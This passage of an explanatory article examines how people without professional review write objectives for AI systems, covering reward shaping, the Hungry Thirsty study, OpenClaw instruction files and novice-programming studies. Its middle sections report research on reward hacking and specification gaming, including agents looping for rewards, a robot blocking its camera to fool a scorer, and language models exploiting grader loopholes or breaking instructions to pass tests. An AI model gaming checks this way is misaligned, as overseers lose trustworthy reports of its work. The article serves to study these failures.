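# Amateur and hobbyist reward design as a source of misaligned AI systems

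## Who sets goals for machines without training, and with what tools?

Amateur reward design is the setting of goals for AI systems by people who work without professional training or review for that kind of system. It covers a parent teaching a toy car to drive itself, a student training a small language model on a gaming computer, and an office worker connecting two web services so that one reacts to the other. In early 2026 the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard, who wrote Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, told an AI agent to install whatever software it needed to make phone calls and to call him when it was ready. The agent called before he had finished the article he was working on.

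Béchard got what he asked for, but his instruction didn't specify which software the agent could install, which phone service it should use or how much it could spend. AI safety researchers have a few terms for what can happen when an instruction leaves such details open.

### The basic terms

An *objective* specifies what a system should achieve. It can be a formula, a scoring program, a rule or a written instruction, such as "Keep the kitchen floor clean" typed into a phone.

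Suppose a hobbyist builds a robot vacuum cleaner that has to learn this job by trial and error. She writes a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number for each situation or action: one point for every gram of dust that reaches the bin, say, and minus a tenth of a point for every bump against the furniture. A learning program then tries out actions and adjusts the robot's behaviour to raise the *return*, the total reward over time. Designers usually count later rewards for less, by multiplying each one by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

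G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, a gram of dust ten steps away adds 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35 points. If the robot can collect only one or the other, a gram right in front of it scores higher than two grams ten steps away, even if the hobbyist would prefer the two grams. Training produces a *policy*, the robot's behaviour in each situation, such as turning left at the table leg or slowing down on the rug.

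A designer who rewards a robot vacuum for each gram of dust it collects is using a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. The robot can weigh the dust in its bin, but it has no sensor for "clean". *Misspecification* is the gap between the objective as written and what its author wanted. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) traces it to a mistake by the designer and uses "specification" broadly, to cover the training environment and algorithm as well as the reward function. Training the vacuum only in a kitchen without a dog would therefore count as misspecification if the designer wanted it to work in homes with dogs.

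A *side effect* is a change that the objective doesn't mention and that often falls on someone other than the user. For example, a robot vacuum might disturb the neighbours by running at three in the morning because its reward function doesn't mention noise. *Specification gaming* is a narrower term for meeting the written objective in a way its author did not want. The robot would be doing this if it tipped out its bin and sucked up the same dust again, earning a point for every gram without making the floor any cleaner. Researchers call this *reward hacking* when the objective is a reward function or a *grader* (a program or model that scores a language model's answers during training).

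None of these definitions mentions the designer's training. Kenton and colleagues point out that firms were notorious for rewarding one thing while hoping for another long before anyone did so with AI.

### Numbers for robots and game players

The hobbyist with the vacuum cleaner would probably start with Gymnasium, a free Python library that gives learning tasks a common format. It is the maintained successor to OpenAI's Gym, which many older tutorials still use. In that format, her program takes in the robot's action at every step and returns the new sensor readings and a reward. Stable-Baselines3, also free, supplies ready-made learning algorithms for any such task, and she can start training with a few lines of code. She needs some Python and an ordinary computer, but she doesn't need to understand the algorithm, and settings such as γ have default values. Neither library requires registration,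 so there is no count of the hobbyists who use them.

LeRobot, a free library from the AI company Hugging Face, serves people with cheap robot arms. It supports learning from rewards, but users normally set the objective by demonstration instead. A person guides the arm through a task several dozen times, and the program trains a policy to copy the movements, including any clumsy ones.

The closest thing to a count of people who have tried reward design comes from DeepRacer, a one-eighteenth-scale self-driving race car with a simulator to train it in. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, built it to teach people reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The user writes a short function that scores the car's position and speed. A common starter version gives 1 point when the car's distance from the centre line is at most a tenth of the track's width, 0.5 when it is at most a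 quarter and 0.1 when it is at most a half. Rewarding intermediate steps in this way is called *reward shaping*. A car that drives at random almost never completes a lap, so it would learn very slowly if it were rewarded only for finishing.

AWS says that over 560,000 people from more than 150 countries took part in its DeepRacer racing league over six years. Beginners could train a car from a web page until December 15, 2025, when AWS ended the service in its web console. Amazon's shop no longer sells the cars. The software is still available as an open-source package, but customers now have to deploy it in their own cloud accounts, at their own expense. AWS lists solution architects, data scientists and DevOps engineers (who keep software running) among the people it expects to set it up.

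### Graders for language models

People who train language models at home usually download an open model and change its behaviour. One way to do this is to train it with a grader that scores its outputs. Tutorials mostly use two free libraries, Hugging Face's TRL and Unsloth. Unsloth reduces the memory needed for training enough that a small model fits on one gaming graphics card.

Both support a method by the name of group relative policy optimization. The model writes several answers to the same prompt and the grader scores each one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that beat the group's average. In the common version, the weight on answer *i* is its score *r* minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

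Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

A hobbyist who wants a recipe assistant might write a grader that gives one point to any answer ending in a shopping list. If one of four answers earns the point, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer a weight of +1.5 and each of the others −0.5. The weights depend only on the scores, not on whether the recipe is edible.

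A grader can be ten lines of Python, or a second language model with written marking instructions. The libraries cost nothing, and a hobbyist without a suitable graphics card can rent one by the hour. Unsloth also publishes notebooks (documents with ready-to-run code) that work on free cloud services if the model is small. A beginner can therefore start by swapping a new grader into someone else's notebook, which takes a little Python and no theory. Download counts for both libraries are a poor guide to the number of hobbyists, because they include automated systems that reinstall the same package many times a day.

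### Instruction files for agents

Béchard used a *consumer agent*, a language model with tools and accounts that carries out tasks for a private user, and wrote no reward function or grader. The program behind the agent, OpenClaw, lets an existing model such as Anthropic's Claude run commands and handle files on the user's own machine, and it takes orders through WhatsApp or Telegram. The developer Peter Steinberger started it in late November 2025. By February the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, saw "claw" becoming the name for a category of agents that generally run on personal hardware, communicate through messaging services, and carry out scheduled tasks as well as direct orders.

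The standing part of such an agent's objective is written in *instruction files*, plain-language texts that set its role, goals and manner. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* reserves SOUL.md for tone, opinions and boundaries, and assigns operating rules to a second file, AGENTS.md. A typical rule in OpenClaw's *Default AGENTS.md* is "Confirm destructive or irreversible actions the user didn't ask for." Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes these files as a scaffold that gives a model a lasting identity and memory without hard-coding either.

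Users don't have to write the files themselves. The personality guide includes a prompt that users can paste in to have the agent rewrite its own SOUL.md and delete any rule that "could appear in an employee handbook". OpenClaw's starter text also invites the agent to update the file as it goes, provided it tells the user. An OpenClaw objective may therefore have three authors: whoever wrote the template, the user, and the model. Unlike a reward function, which stays the same until somebody edits it, the objective may differ within a month from the text the user approved.

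OpenClaw is free, but users either pay for access to a commercial model or run an open one on hardware at home. Some buy a computer for this. The DeepLearning.AI article *Agents Unleashed* reported that Mac minis sold out when hobbyists sought separate machines to run agents around the clock. OpenClaw is also becoming easier to use. Its instructions for a first run still include typed commands to create a folder and copy the templates into it, but *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026) described a new version in August that makes conversation the main screen, much as in ChatGPT. When Steinberger announced a move to OpenAI on his blog, steipete, he said he aimed to build an agent "even my mum can use".

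It is hard to estimate how many people use OpenClaw. When it became a non-profit foundation in July 2026, it announced 4.5 million "new claws" a week. Half a year at that rate would come to well over a hundred million, so the figure probably counts downloads or installations, many of them repeats. The project had 196,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by mid-February, according to Willison, but people use stars as bookmarks, so they show only interest. Nearly 30,000 people had signed up for OpenClaw's public meetings by July, which is a reasonable minimum for the number of committed users. The foundation also says that millions of people build software this way, many of whom had never written a line of code, which is plausible but hard to check. Franzen found that public interest had fallen substantially since its peak in March.

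### Trigger-action rules

A *trigger-action rule* has the form "if this happens, do that", such as "if the front door opens after sunset, switch on the hall light". The software doesn't learn and runs the rule exactly as its author wrote it. The author wants light for people coming home, but that purpose isn't recorded anywhere in the system. The opening door is a proxy for a person arriving, just as grams of dust were a proxy for a clean floor.

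Home Assistant, free software that connects lights, locks, heating and sensors from different makers, is a leading tool in private homes. Its parent, the Open Home Foundation, estimates that over 2.28 million households use it and reports that installations grew 28% in 2025. A later Home Assistant page raises the estimate to over 2.7 million. Home Assistant receives data from 661,006 active installations and believes that fewer than a quarter of users share theirs, which implies at least 2.6 million installations. The Open Home Foundation's *Anonymous and open to all* reports a survey answered by enthusiasts, who typically ran between 11 and 200 devices. Most had started out of an interest in technology, and over half the households had a cat or a dog, which can set off a simple motion sensor.

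Zapier does the same job for web services, without code. A user might have it copy every new customer enquiry from an email account into a spreadsheet. Zapier reports that 3.4 million businesses use it, that users have built more than 25 million automations, and that it connects to over 9,000 apps. Its subscription price depends on how many tasks the automations perform each month, according to the investment-research firm Sacra.

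The rival n8n has a free edition for people who can run their own server. In May 2026 n8n counted 1.7 million monthly active builders, which Sacra attributes to the free edition. Sacra also found that more than 80% of n8n's workflows involved AI agents by late 2025. A rule may therefore now read "if an email arrives, let a language model decide what to do", and the person who writes it is instructing an agent but may not think of it that way.

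### What makes a builder an amateur

All these figures count users, many of whom are professionals. Zapier counts businesses, and n8n has over 1,400 enterprise customers. Installation counts cannot show who is an amateur, because the word here describes a setting rather than a level of skill.

In a professional setting, a second person reviews the objective before the system runs, someone writes test cases with expected results in advance, and someone is on call if the system fails at night. At home, these jobs usually fall to one person, who skips them more often than not. Steinberger was an experienced developer when he began OpenClaw as what he called a "playground project". Willison quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, on buying a Mac mini to tinker with claws. Few people know more about language models than Karpathy, but a claw on his desk would still have no second person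 to review its objective.

A trainee is not working as an amateur if their first reward function goes through a company's review and test plan, but an accountant is if they automate the office's invoices with nobody to check the rule. The same software can be used in both settings. Franzen notes that in OpenClaw 2.0, a user with limited access can request administrator rights, which another administrator has to approve. A person who runs the program alone is its only administrator, so they don't have this check.

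### Four tests of a distinct problem

Professionals also misspecify objectives, so examples of amateur failures alone cannot show that amateurs are a separate source of misaligned systems. Showing this requires comparing amateur and professional design, which could differ in any one of four ways without differing in the others.

Amateurs might make errors more often than trained designers. To find out, someone has to give both groups the same task and count how many of the resulting objectives miss what the designer wanted. Incident reports aren't enough, because a larger group can produce more failures even if its error rate is no higher.

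Amateurs and professionals might also make different kinds of errors at the same rate. Perhaps a professional overlooks a rare case while an amateur leaves out a whole constraint, such as a spending limit. If their errors are of the same kind, the checks that AI companies have developed for their own systems should also work for hobby tools. Otherwise, somebody has to design new ones.

The same mistake does less damage when a reviewer finds it on the first day than when a stranger finds it after a month, so a comparison should also cover how long errors last and who notices them. Tools matter as much as people here, because a *default guardrail*, a check or limit that is active unless the user turns it off, can make up for not having a colleague to review the work.

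Finally, the harm from hobbyists' mistakes might spread differently from the harm from a company's. A company that runs one system for ten million customers can spread a mistake to all of them overnight, and can withdraw it just as fast. When ten million hobbyists each run their own system, most of their mistakes may affect only their own homes, but people copy one another's templates, and nobody can recall a bad one.

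## How does a simple objective lead to unwanted behaviour?

Training increases the total reward a system collects over time, but most people who write a reward function think about which situations are good and which are bad. Rewards that rank situations sensibly can still produce very bad behaviour when they are added up, even in a game small enough to work out by hand.

### A total and a ranking

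In compact form, the return is

G = Σ γᵗrₜ

where t counts the steps. If the reward is the same number r at every step and the task never ends, the sum comes to r / (1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, a reward of 0.3 a step adds up to 30, so a system does better by collecting it for ever than by earning a single prize of 20.

A ranking of situations doesn't show how long each one lasts or what the system has to go through to reach a better one, but the return depends on both. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed people encountering this difference in a task called Hungry Thirsty.

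The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls in between. At each of 200 steps, an agent can move one square, eat or drink. It can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. It counts as hungry unless it has just eaten, and the aim is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger.

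The researchers asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to write the reward function, which meant choosing one number for each combination of hunger and thirst. One participant reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, and that being both was worst. The participant chose these rewards per step:

| Situation | Reward |
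|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

This ranking is reasonable, because an agent that is only hungry can go and eat, whereas a thirsty one has to find water first. But Booth and colleagues report that the best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and keep drinking, without ever eating.

### Why the agent stays at the water

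A simplified round trip shows the problem with the participant's numbers. The agent starts at the water, walks to the food, eats until it becomes thirsty, and then walks back. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step, so a meal lasts 10 steps on average.

| | Food 9 steps away | Food 3 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Walk out, hungry only | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 | 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 |
| Eat, neither hungry nor thirsty | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
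| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 × −1 = −9 | 3 × −1 = −3 |
| Total reward | 3.7 | 7.9 |
| Steps | 28 | 16 |
| Reward per step | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Reward per step at the water | 0.3 | 0.3 |

When the food is 9 steps away, the trip yields less than half as much reward per step as standing at the water. The trip yields more when the food is 3 steps away, so the same four numbers produce the behaviour the participant wanted. The two options yield equal reward per step at a distance between 5 and 6 steps.

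The table leaves out discounting and the chance that the agent becomes thirsty on the way to the food. In the actual task, the agent has a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of arriving without thirst on the long walk and a 73% chance on the short one. Both trips are therefore worth less than the table shows, and the short trip's lead is smaller.

The problem comes from the sizes of the rewards rather than how they rank the four situations. Rewards of 1, 0, −0.01 and −0.02 give the same ranking, but with them the long trip earns about 0.35 a step and staying at the water earns nothing. The participant meant the 0.3 as a small reward for not being thirsty, but an agent can collect it at every step without taking any risk. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for everything else would also have worked, because it matches what the researchers were counting.

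### Passing one test and failing the next

The table also shows how an objective can pass its author's test and fail elsewhere. Each time a participant trained a new agent, the software placed the food and water at random. In four of the twelve possible layouts, the food and water are in opposite corners, which is the hard case. Someone who trained three agents, the minimum in the study, had about a 30% chance of never seeing the hard case.

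Booth and colleagues illustrate this failure with a different participant's rewards: −0.05 when the agent is both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it is only one of these, and 1 when it is neither. These rewards work when the food and water are in neighbouring corners but fail when they are in opposite ones. In the simplified arithmetic, the 9-step trip earns 0.502 a step against 0.5 for staying put, so even a small chance of becoming thirsty on the way out makes staying put the better choice. The participant told the researchers that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still submitted a reward function that contained one. A little over half of the participants' final reward functions failed in at least one layout.

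A designer may also not have tested a reward function with different learning algorithm settings. Booth and colleagues tried one that gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for everything else. With γ at 0.8, agents averaged roughly 87,000 to 102,000 of their 400,000 training steps without hunger. With γ at 0.99, they averaged 5,000 to 20,000. When the researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents did with them, the ranking at one value of γ barely predicted the ranking at the other. A hobbyist who copies a reward function from a tutorial but runs it with another library's default settings may get quite different behaviour.

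### Loops, side effects, bad measurements and untested conditions

The drinking agent is an example of a rewarded loop, in which a system repeatedly collects the same reward without getting closer to what the designer wants. In the best-known case, which *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites as a typical failure, a boat in a racing game circled to collect power-ups instead of following the track. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) lists three Atari games in which agents repeated a poor route for a small recurring reward. Such loops are common because the value of a repeatable reward, r / (1 − γ), grows without limit as γ approaches 1, while a prize for finishing is collected only once. Anyone who watches the system for a few minutes will probably notice the loop, which a graph of its rising reward won't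 show.

Side effects that the reward omits are harder to see, because the designer isn't measuring them. Pan and colleagues trained agents to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, with a reward that counted health risk but not cost. Agents with larger neural networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. At $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, their treatment cost more overall than the smaller networks' treatment. Whether this is a failure depends on who pays, since a wealthy patient might want exactly this treatment while a poorer one might have to ration it.

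A faulty sensor or grader gives credit for something that didn't happen. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that learned to place itself between the camera and the object it had to grasp, which fooled the program that scored it. Adding another check doesn't always help. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about pictures and gave extra credit for visual evidence, which they detected by matching keywords. The models could earn the credit by naming objects without really using the picture. The share of answers that exploited the reward rose at all four model sizes, from 25.5% to 27.7% in the smallest. When a second AI model judged the evidence instead, the share fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. That test used charts, while the first used safety questions, so the difference may not be entirely due to the judge.

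Sometimes the objective and the measurements work in every case the author tried but fail in cases the author left out. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for single features, such as a database's commands for joining tables and for grouping rows. Hidden tests combined those features, as a real user would. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but on programs of more than 25,000 lines they scored as much as 100 percentage points lower on the hidden tests.

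Not all of these mechanisms require learning. A person who writes a trigger-action rule can also overlook a side effect, rely on a bad sensor or forget to test the rule when guests are staying.

### Too little detail and too much

An objective can lead to unwanted behaviour because of the detail it includes as well as the detail it leaves out. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) formally define both problems in *Goals vs. Rewards*. They start from a particular behaviour that the designer wants, and count an objective as correct if that behaviour is among the best ways to satisfy it.

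A correct objective is *underspecified* if other behaviours satisfy it as well as the wanted one. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes every behaviour optimal, including the wanted one. Béchard's instruction to the phone-calling agent is a more ordinary example, since a free program and an expensive subscription would both have met it.

An objective is *overspecified* if it singles out the wanted behaviour but a smaller objective would too. Rani and colleagues measure the size of a reward function by its number of non-zero entries. Suppose a robot has to bring a suitcase to the door, and a single reward for arriving with it is enough to make the robot take the route the designer wants. If the designer also gives points for touching the handle, lifting the case and crossing the rug, the objective is overspecified.

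Underspecification can lead to surprises and specification gaming, while overspecification tends to rule out good solutions that the author didn't think of. In the suitcase example, the robot might keep crossing the rug after somebody has cleared a shorter path.

The participant's rewards in Hungry Thirsty fit neither description, at least when the food is far away, because they don't make the wanted behaviour optimal. They do show the risk of adding rewards to fix an underspecified objective. Each added reward gives the system something else to collect, as the 0.3 for not being thirsty did.

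### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Since nobody can write down everything they care about, it would be useful to know when a simplified objective is safe. Skalse and colleagues use a strict test. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that it puts in the wrong order:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′), but J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Here J is a policy's average return. If no such pair exists, a system that improves its score on the proxy can never lower its score on the true objective.

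"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all of which matter equally to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, this proxy reward is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy never scores a worse set of clean rooms above a better one, even though it omits the kitchen.

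The second proxy is safe only if the robot always cleans a given room or never does. Suppose the robot can also act at random. One policy cleans only the attic, on half of all days, and another cleans only the kitchen, every day. The first policy scores 0.5 under the proxy and the second scores 0, but the owner values them at 0.5 and 1, so the proxy again ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If a system can choose from all policies, including random ones, a proxy for a non-constant objective is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same value or ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does. The first kind of proxy is useless for training, and the second doesn't simplify the objective in any useful sense. The result still holds if the system can choose only from policies that score well on the proxy, or only from those that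 are nearly free of randomness.

The result changes if the system chooses from a finite list of policies. If those policies differ in what they do, there is always a proxy that can't be hacked and is neither useless nor equivalent to the true objective. The designer may not find such a proxy, but the theorem suggests that a rough objective is safer in a robot vacuum with five fixed cleaning programs than in one that can learn any movement.

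The theorem holds whoever wrote the proxy, so a designer's training and experience don't provide a way around it. But a proxy is hackable if a reversal exists anywhere, and the system may never encounter it. Many reversals are also harmless. As Skalse and colleagues point out, an agent learning to wash dishes could in principle earn a low score by solving climate change instead, but designers don't need to plan for that.

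### Stronger systems and the same flaw

A system's capability may affect how likely it is to find a harmful reversal. Pan and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to measure this in 2022. They wrote nine deliberately flawed proxies for four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained agents on each proxy, using neural networks of different sizes, and scored the results by the true objective. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest.

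In five of the nine cases, the true score fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell suddenly when the agents switched strategy. The clearest example is a motorway with a slip road. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge their cars into the traffic, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway could keep moving, but the passengers on the slip road never arrived.

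The type of flaw seems to have mattered. Four of the nine proxies included the right things but gave one of them the wrong weight, and the true score fell in only one of these cases. The other five measured something different from the true objective or covered only part of the road, and the true score fell in four of them. Nine cases are too few for a general rule, but they suggest that a hobbyist should worry more about what a reward function measures than about whether a penalty should be 0.1 or 0.2. In most cases the proxy and the true score also rose and fell together, so checking that a proxy usually agrees with the true objective would not have been enough to catch the problem.

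These were small networks that learned a single task from scratch. Recent work on language models supports the finding in some settings and contradicts it in others. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) report the closest match in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained models to solve programming problems with a grader that had three known loopholes. For example, a solution could pass by returning an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with. By the end of training, 8% of the solutions from a model with 1.5 billion parameters passed the flawed grader but failed a complete set of tests. The rate was 48% at 7 billion parameters and 65% at 14 billion.

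The length of training also mattered. The 14-billion-parameter model's score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while its score from the flawed grader climbed to 0.86. Someone who checked the model's real performance at step 100 and then let training run overnight would have ended up with a much worse model, despite its higher score from the flawed grader.

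Yao and colleagues found the opposite trend. Their simplest reward scored only the form of an answer and strongly favoured refusing to answer. The share of answers that exploited this reward fell from 42.6% for a model with 2 billion parameters to 33.2% at 4 billion, 19.1% at 8 billion and 18.3% at 32 billion. But even at 32 billion parameters, a judge model rated 54.9% of the answers as worse than those the same model gave before this training. Comparing answers with reference answers reduced exploitation at every size, to 11.9% in the largest model.

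A plausible explanation is that the two flaws differ in how hard they are to exploit. Any model can refuse to answer, so more skill wouldn't help a small model exploit that flaw. Tricking a test program takes some knowledge of how the program works, which the smallest model in the coding study may have lacked. Neither team tested this explanation directly. The results of a third experiment fall between the two. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models trained with a weak grader on medical questions gave better answers overall, but the proportion of newly credited points that a panel of stronger judges rejected grew at a comparable rate at every size.

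Comparisons between finished commercial models are harder to interpret. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions. More capable models generally did this more often, though newer Claude models did it less than an older one. GPT-5 did it in 54% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark. Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests, but every model had some gap. A gap can also appear without any exploitation, because a weak model may be unable to make the parts of a large program work together. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such evaluations, warns against using these comparisons to infer the effect of model size, because the models also differ in training, instructions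 and tasks.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four models with versions that had been trained further, mainly with reinforcement learning for reasoning. Across eight settings, including sales and customer service, the later versions gamed their instructions between 32% and 170% more often. Giving a model more room to reason had a weaker effect, increasing gaming in some settings and reducing it in others.

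The 2022 finding therefore holds best where a flaw takes skill to exploit. A hobbyist won't see such a flaw while their model is too small to exploit it. Someone who then switches to a larger model but keeps the same home-made grader has changed the conditions of the test, much as the participants in Hungry Thirsty did when the food moved to the opposite corner.

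## Do amateurs write worse objectives than experts?

Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people at four US research universities to write rewards for Hungry Thirsty, the grid game with food and water. All had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth. Seventeen were PhD students, one was a postdoctoral researcher, and the other twelve were master's students or advanced undergraduates. Sixteen of the 30 (53%) still submitted rewards that failed in at least one layout.

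Training in reinforcement learning therefore doesn't prevent errors, even in a small game with only four numbers to choose, but it might make errors less common. Other researchers have watched people with little or no training write objectives, but they used different tasks, and the choice of task greatly affects how many people fail.

### What people with training do

The Hungry Thirsty participants worked alone for an hour and could train as many agents as time allowed. On average, each tried about four reward functions. This trial and error resembles ordinary practice. Of the 24 experienced practitioners Booth and colleagues surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward function that way.

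All but one of the 30 participants added rewards or penalties for intermediate situations, although all the available learning algorithms could learn from the simplest correct reward, one point for each step without hunger. In the standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise against this, on the grounds that a reward should specify what an agent should achieve, not how.

The researchers asked participants to think aloud, and the participants' comments suggest why so many failed. Twenty-five of the 30 (83%) ranked the situations from best to worst and turned the ranking into numbers. Only nine (30%) mentioned that rewards add up over time or that the agent might spend longer in some situations than in others. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards.

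The size of the grid may also have mattered. The first 12 participants had a six-by-six grid, where the food and water could be up to 16 steps apart, and eight of them failed (67%). After watching them struggle, the researchers switched to a four-by-four grid with a longest walk of nine steps, and eight of the remaining 18 failed (44%). Chance could explain the gap between such small groups, but a longer walk does increase the agent's incentive to stay at the water. The overall failure rate of 53% therefore depends partly on how many people got the larger grid.

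### What people without training do

Rani and colleagues ran the closest equivalent with 15 members of the public, recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. The participants watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car picking up a passenger. After each video, they had to write an objective that would produce the same behaviour, once as a goal and once as a reward function. For the goal, they listed the facts that should be true at the end. For the reward function, they filled in a table, giving points for taking a certain action while a certain fact was true.

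Each participant wrote three objectives in each format, for a total of 45 per format. Participants got 21 of the reward functions right (47%) but only eight of the goals (18%), although Rani and colleagues had expected goals to be easier to get right. Participants preferred writing goals, which 87% found easier, and they spent about 82 seconds on each goal, compared with 149 seconds on each reward function.

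Participants' most frequent mistake with goals was to include a condition that was true only partway through the video. For example, a participant might list "the robot is holding the suitcase" even though the robot puts it down at the end. The robot can never reach a goal that requires it both to be holding the suitcase and to have put it down. The same mistake did less harm in the reward table, which can give points both for picking up the suitcase and for delivering it. Sixteen of the 21 correct rewards had more entries than they needed.

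The original videos may have made the task harder. In a version with added animations showing when facts stopped being true, 11 of 15 goals (73%) and 10 of 15 rewards (67%) were correct. Only five people took part, so the smaller improvement in rewards could easily be luck. In another version, 15 people worked on the suitcase task alone and gave points for facts without specifying actions. Two-thirds of their goals and the same share of their rewards were correct.

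### Why the two 47% figures are not comparable

In Hungry Thirsty, 47% of the trained participants wrote rewards that worked in every layout, and in the main video study, 47% of the untrained participants wrote correct rewards. The matching figures are a coincidence and don't show that the two groups are equally good at writing rewards.

The untrained participants had an easier target in some ways. They saw the behaviour they had to produce, and it only had to work in one fixed situation with no randomness. The trained participants had to work out the best behaviour themselves and write a single reward function for 12 layouts, in a game where the agent could become thirsty at any step. But the trained participants had an hour, an agent to test their ideas on and only four numbers to set, while the untrained participants spent two and a half minutes on a table with roughly 24 to 35 entries.

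The scoring matters just as much, because training either makes no difference to the success rate or nearly doubles it, depending on which layouts one counts. If Booth and colleagues had counted only the layouts with food and water in neighbouring corners, 83% of the trained participants would have passed.

The video tasks also left out the main trap in Hungry Thirsty, which is that an agent can get stuck in a loop. The tasks were simple enough for participants to list every relevant fact, which is rarely possible in a real home. Rani and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and call their findings preliminary. Some of the 15 participants also weren't complete novices. Five had taken a course in AI, and three rated their own knowledge of it as advanced or expert.

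### Household robots with 409 users

A much larger study tested people on tasks closer to what a hobbyist might want from a robot. Ayalew, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, asked 409 people from Prolific to program a simulated robot in a four-room home. About a third had some programming experience, and 7.6% had some experience with reinforcement learning. Each person attempted three of ten tasks, such as taking coffee to someone who might be in any room.

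The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four drag-and-drop block interfaces. In two of them, the robot learned its behaviour through reinforcement learning. Users of the goals-only interface stated the results they wanted and gave each one a high, medium or low priority, which the software turned into a reward of 5, 3 or 1. Users of the fuller version also had to list the actions the robot could try and the facts it should keep track of. The other two interfaces involved no learning, and users wrote either a sequence of instructions or a set of trigger-action rules.

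| Interface | Correct programs | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of instructions | 72% | 4.12 |
| Trigger-action rules | 68% | 4.31 |
| Goals only | 60% | 4.05 |
| Goals, actions and facts | 51% | 3.63 |

People made plenty of mistakes even when no learning was involved, so reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the failures. Results with goals differed significantly from results with instructions, but not from results with trigger-action rules. Goals worked better than rules when an object could be in any of several rooms, because the rules had to cover every room. The fuller interface gave people more control and produced the worst results. About half of the people who got it wrong had left out an action or a fact the robot needed.

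These success rates are probably a little high, because Ayalew and colleagues excluded 53 people who submitted empty programs, about 11% of everyone who finished. They also had participants set priority levels instead of numerical rewards, because even experts find the numbers difficult. The results therefore mostly reflect whether people can pick the right goals and put them in order.

Of the 50 people who submitted incorrect programs with the goals-only interface, 17 had written a goal for each step of the task instead of the final result. The same habit spoiled the goals in the suitcase videos. It can leave a robot with no incentive to finish the task. Suppose a user gives high priority both to holding the coffee and to having delivered it. If the robot earns 5 points a step in either situation, it gains nothing by making the delivery. Ayalew and colleagues report that participants' mistakes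 often made the robot stand still or behave in ways they didn't expect.

Another ten of the 50 chose a goal that made sense for a person but not for the robot, which could sense only the room it was in and had no memory of the others. The robot had to be in the kitchen to confirm that no toys were left there, but a user who had just watched it carry the last toy out might not think to send it back.

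### Students and experts in the same games

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a 2018 paper by Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues, *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*. It tested 48 computer science students and three experienced programmers who had worked with reinforcement learning. The paper compared several ways to speed up learning, and only 32 of the students wrote rewards. Sixteen wrote them for Pursuit, in which two predators chase their prey around a grid, and 16 for Super Mario. Both games already had a basic reward for doing well. The students had 45 minutes to add shaping rewards that would help an agent learn faster or play better in the end.

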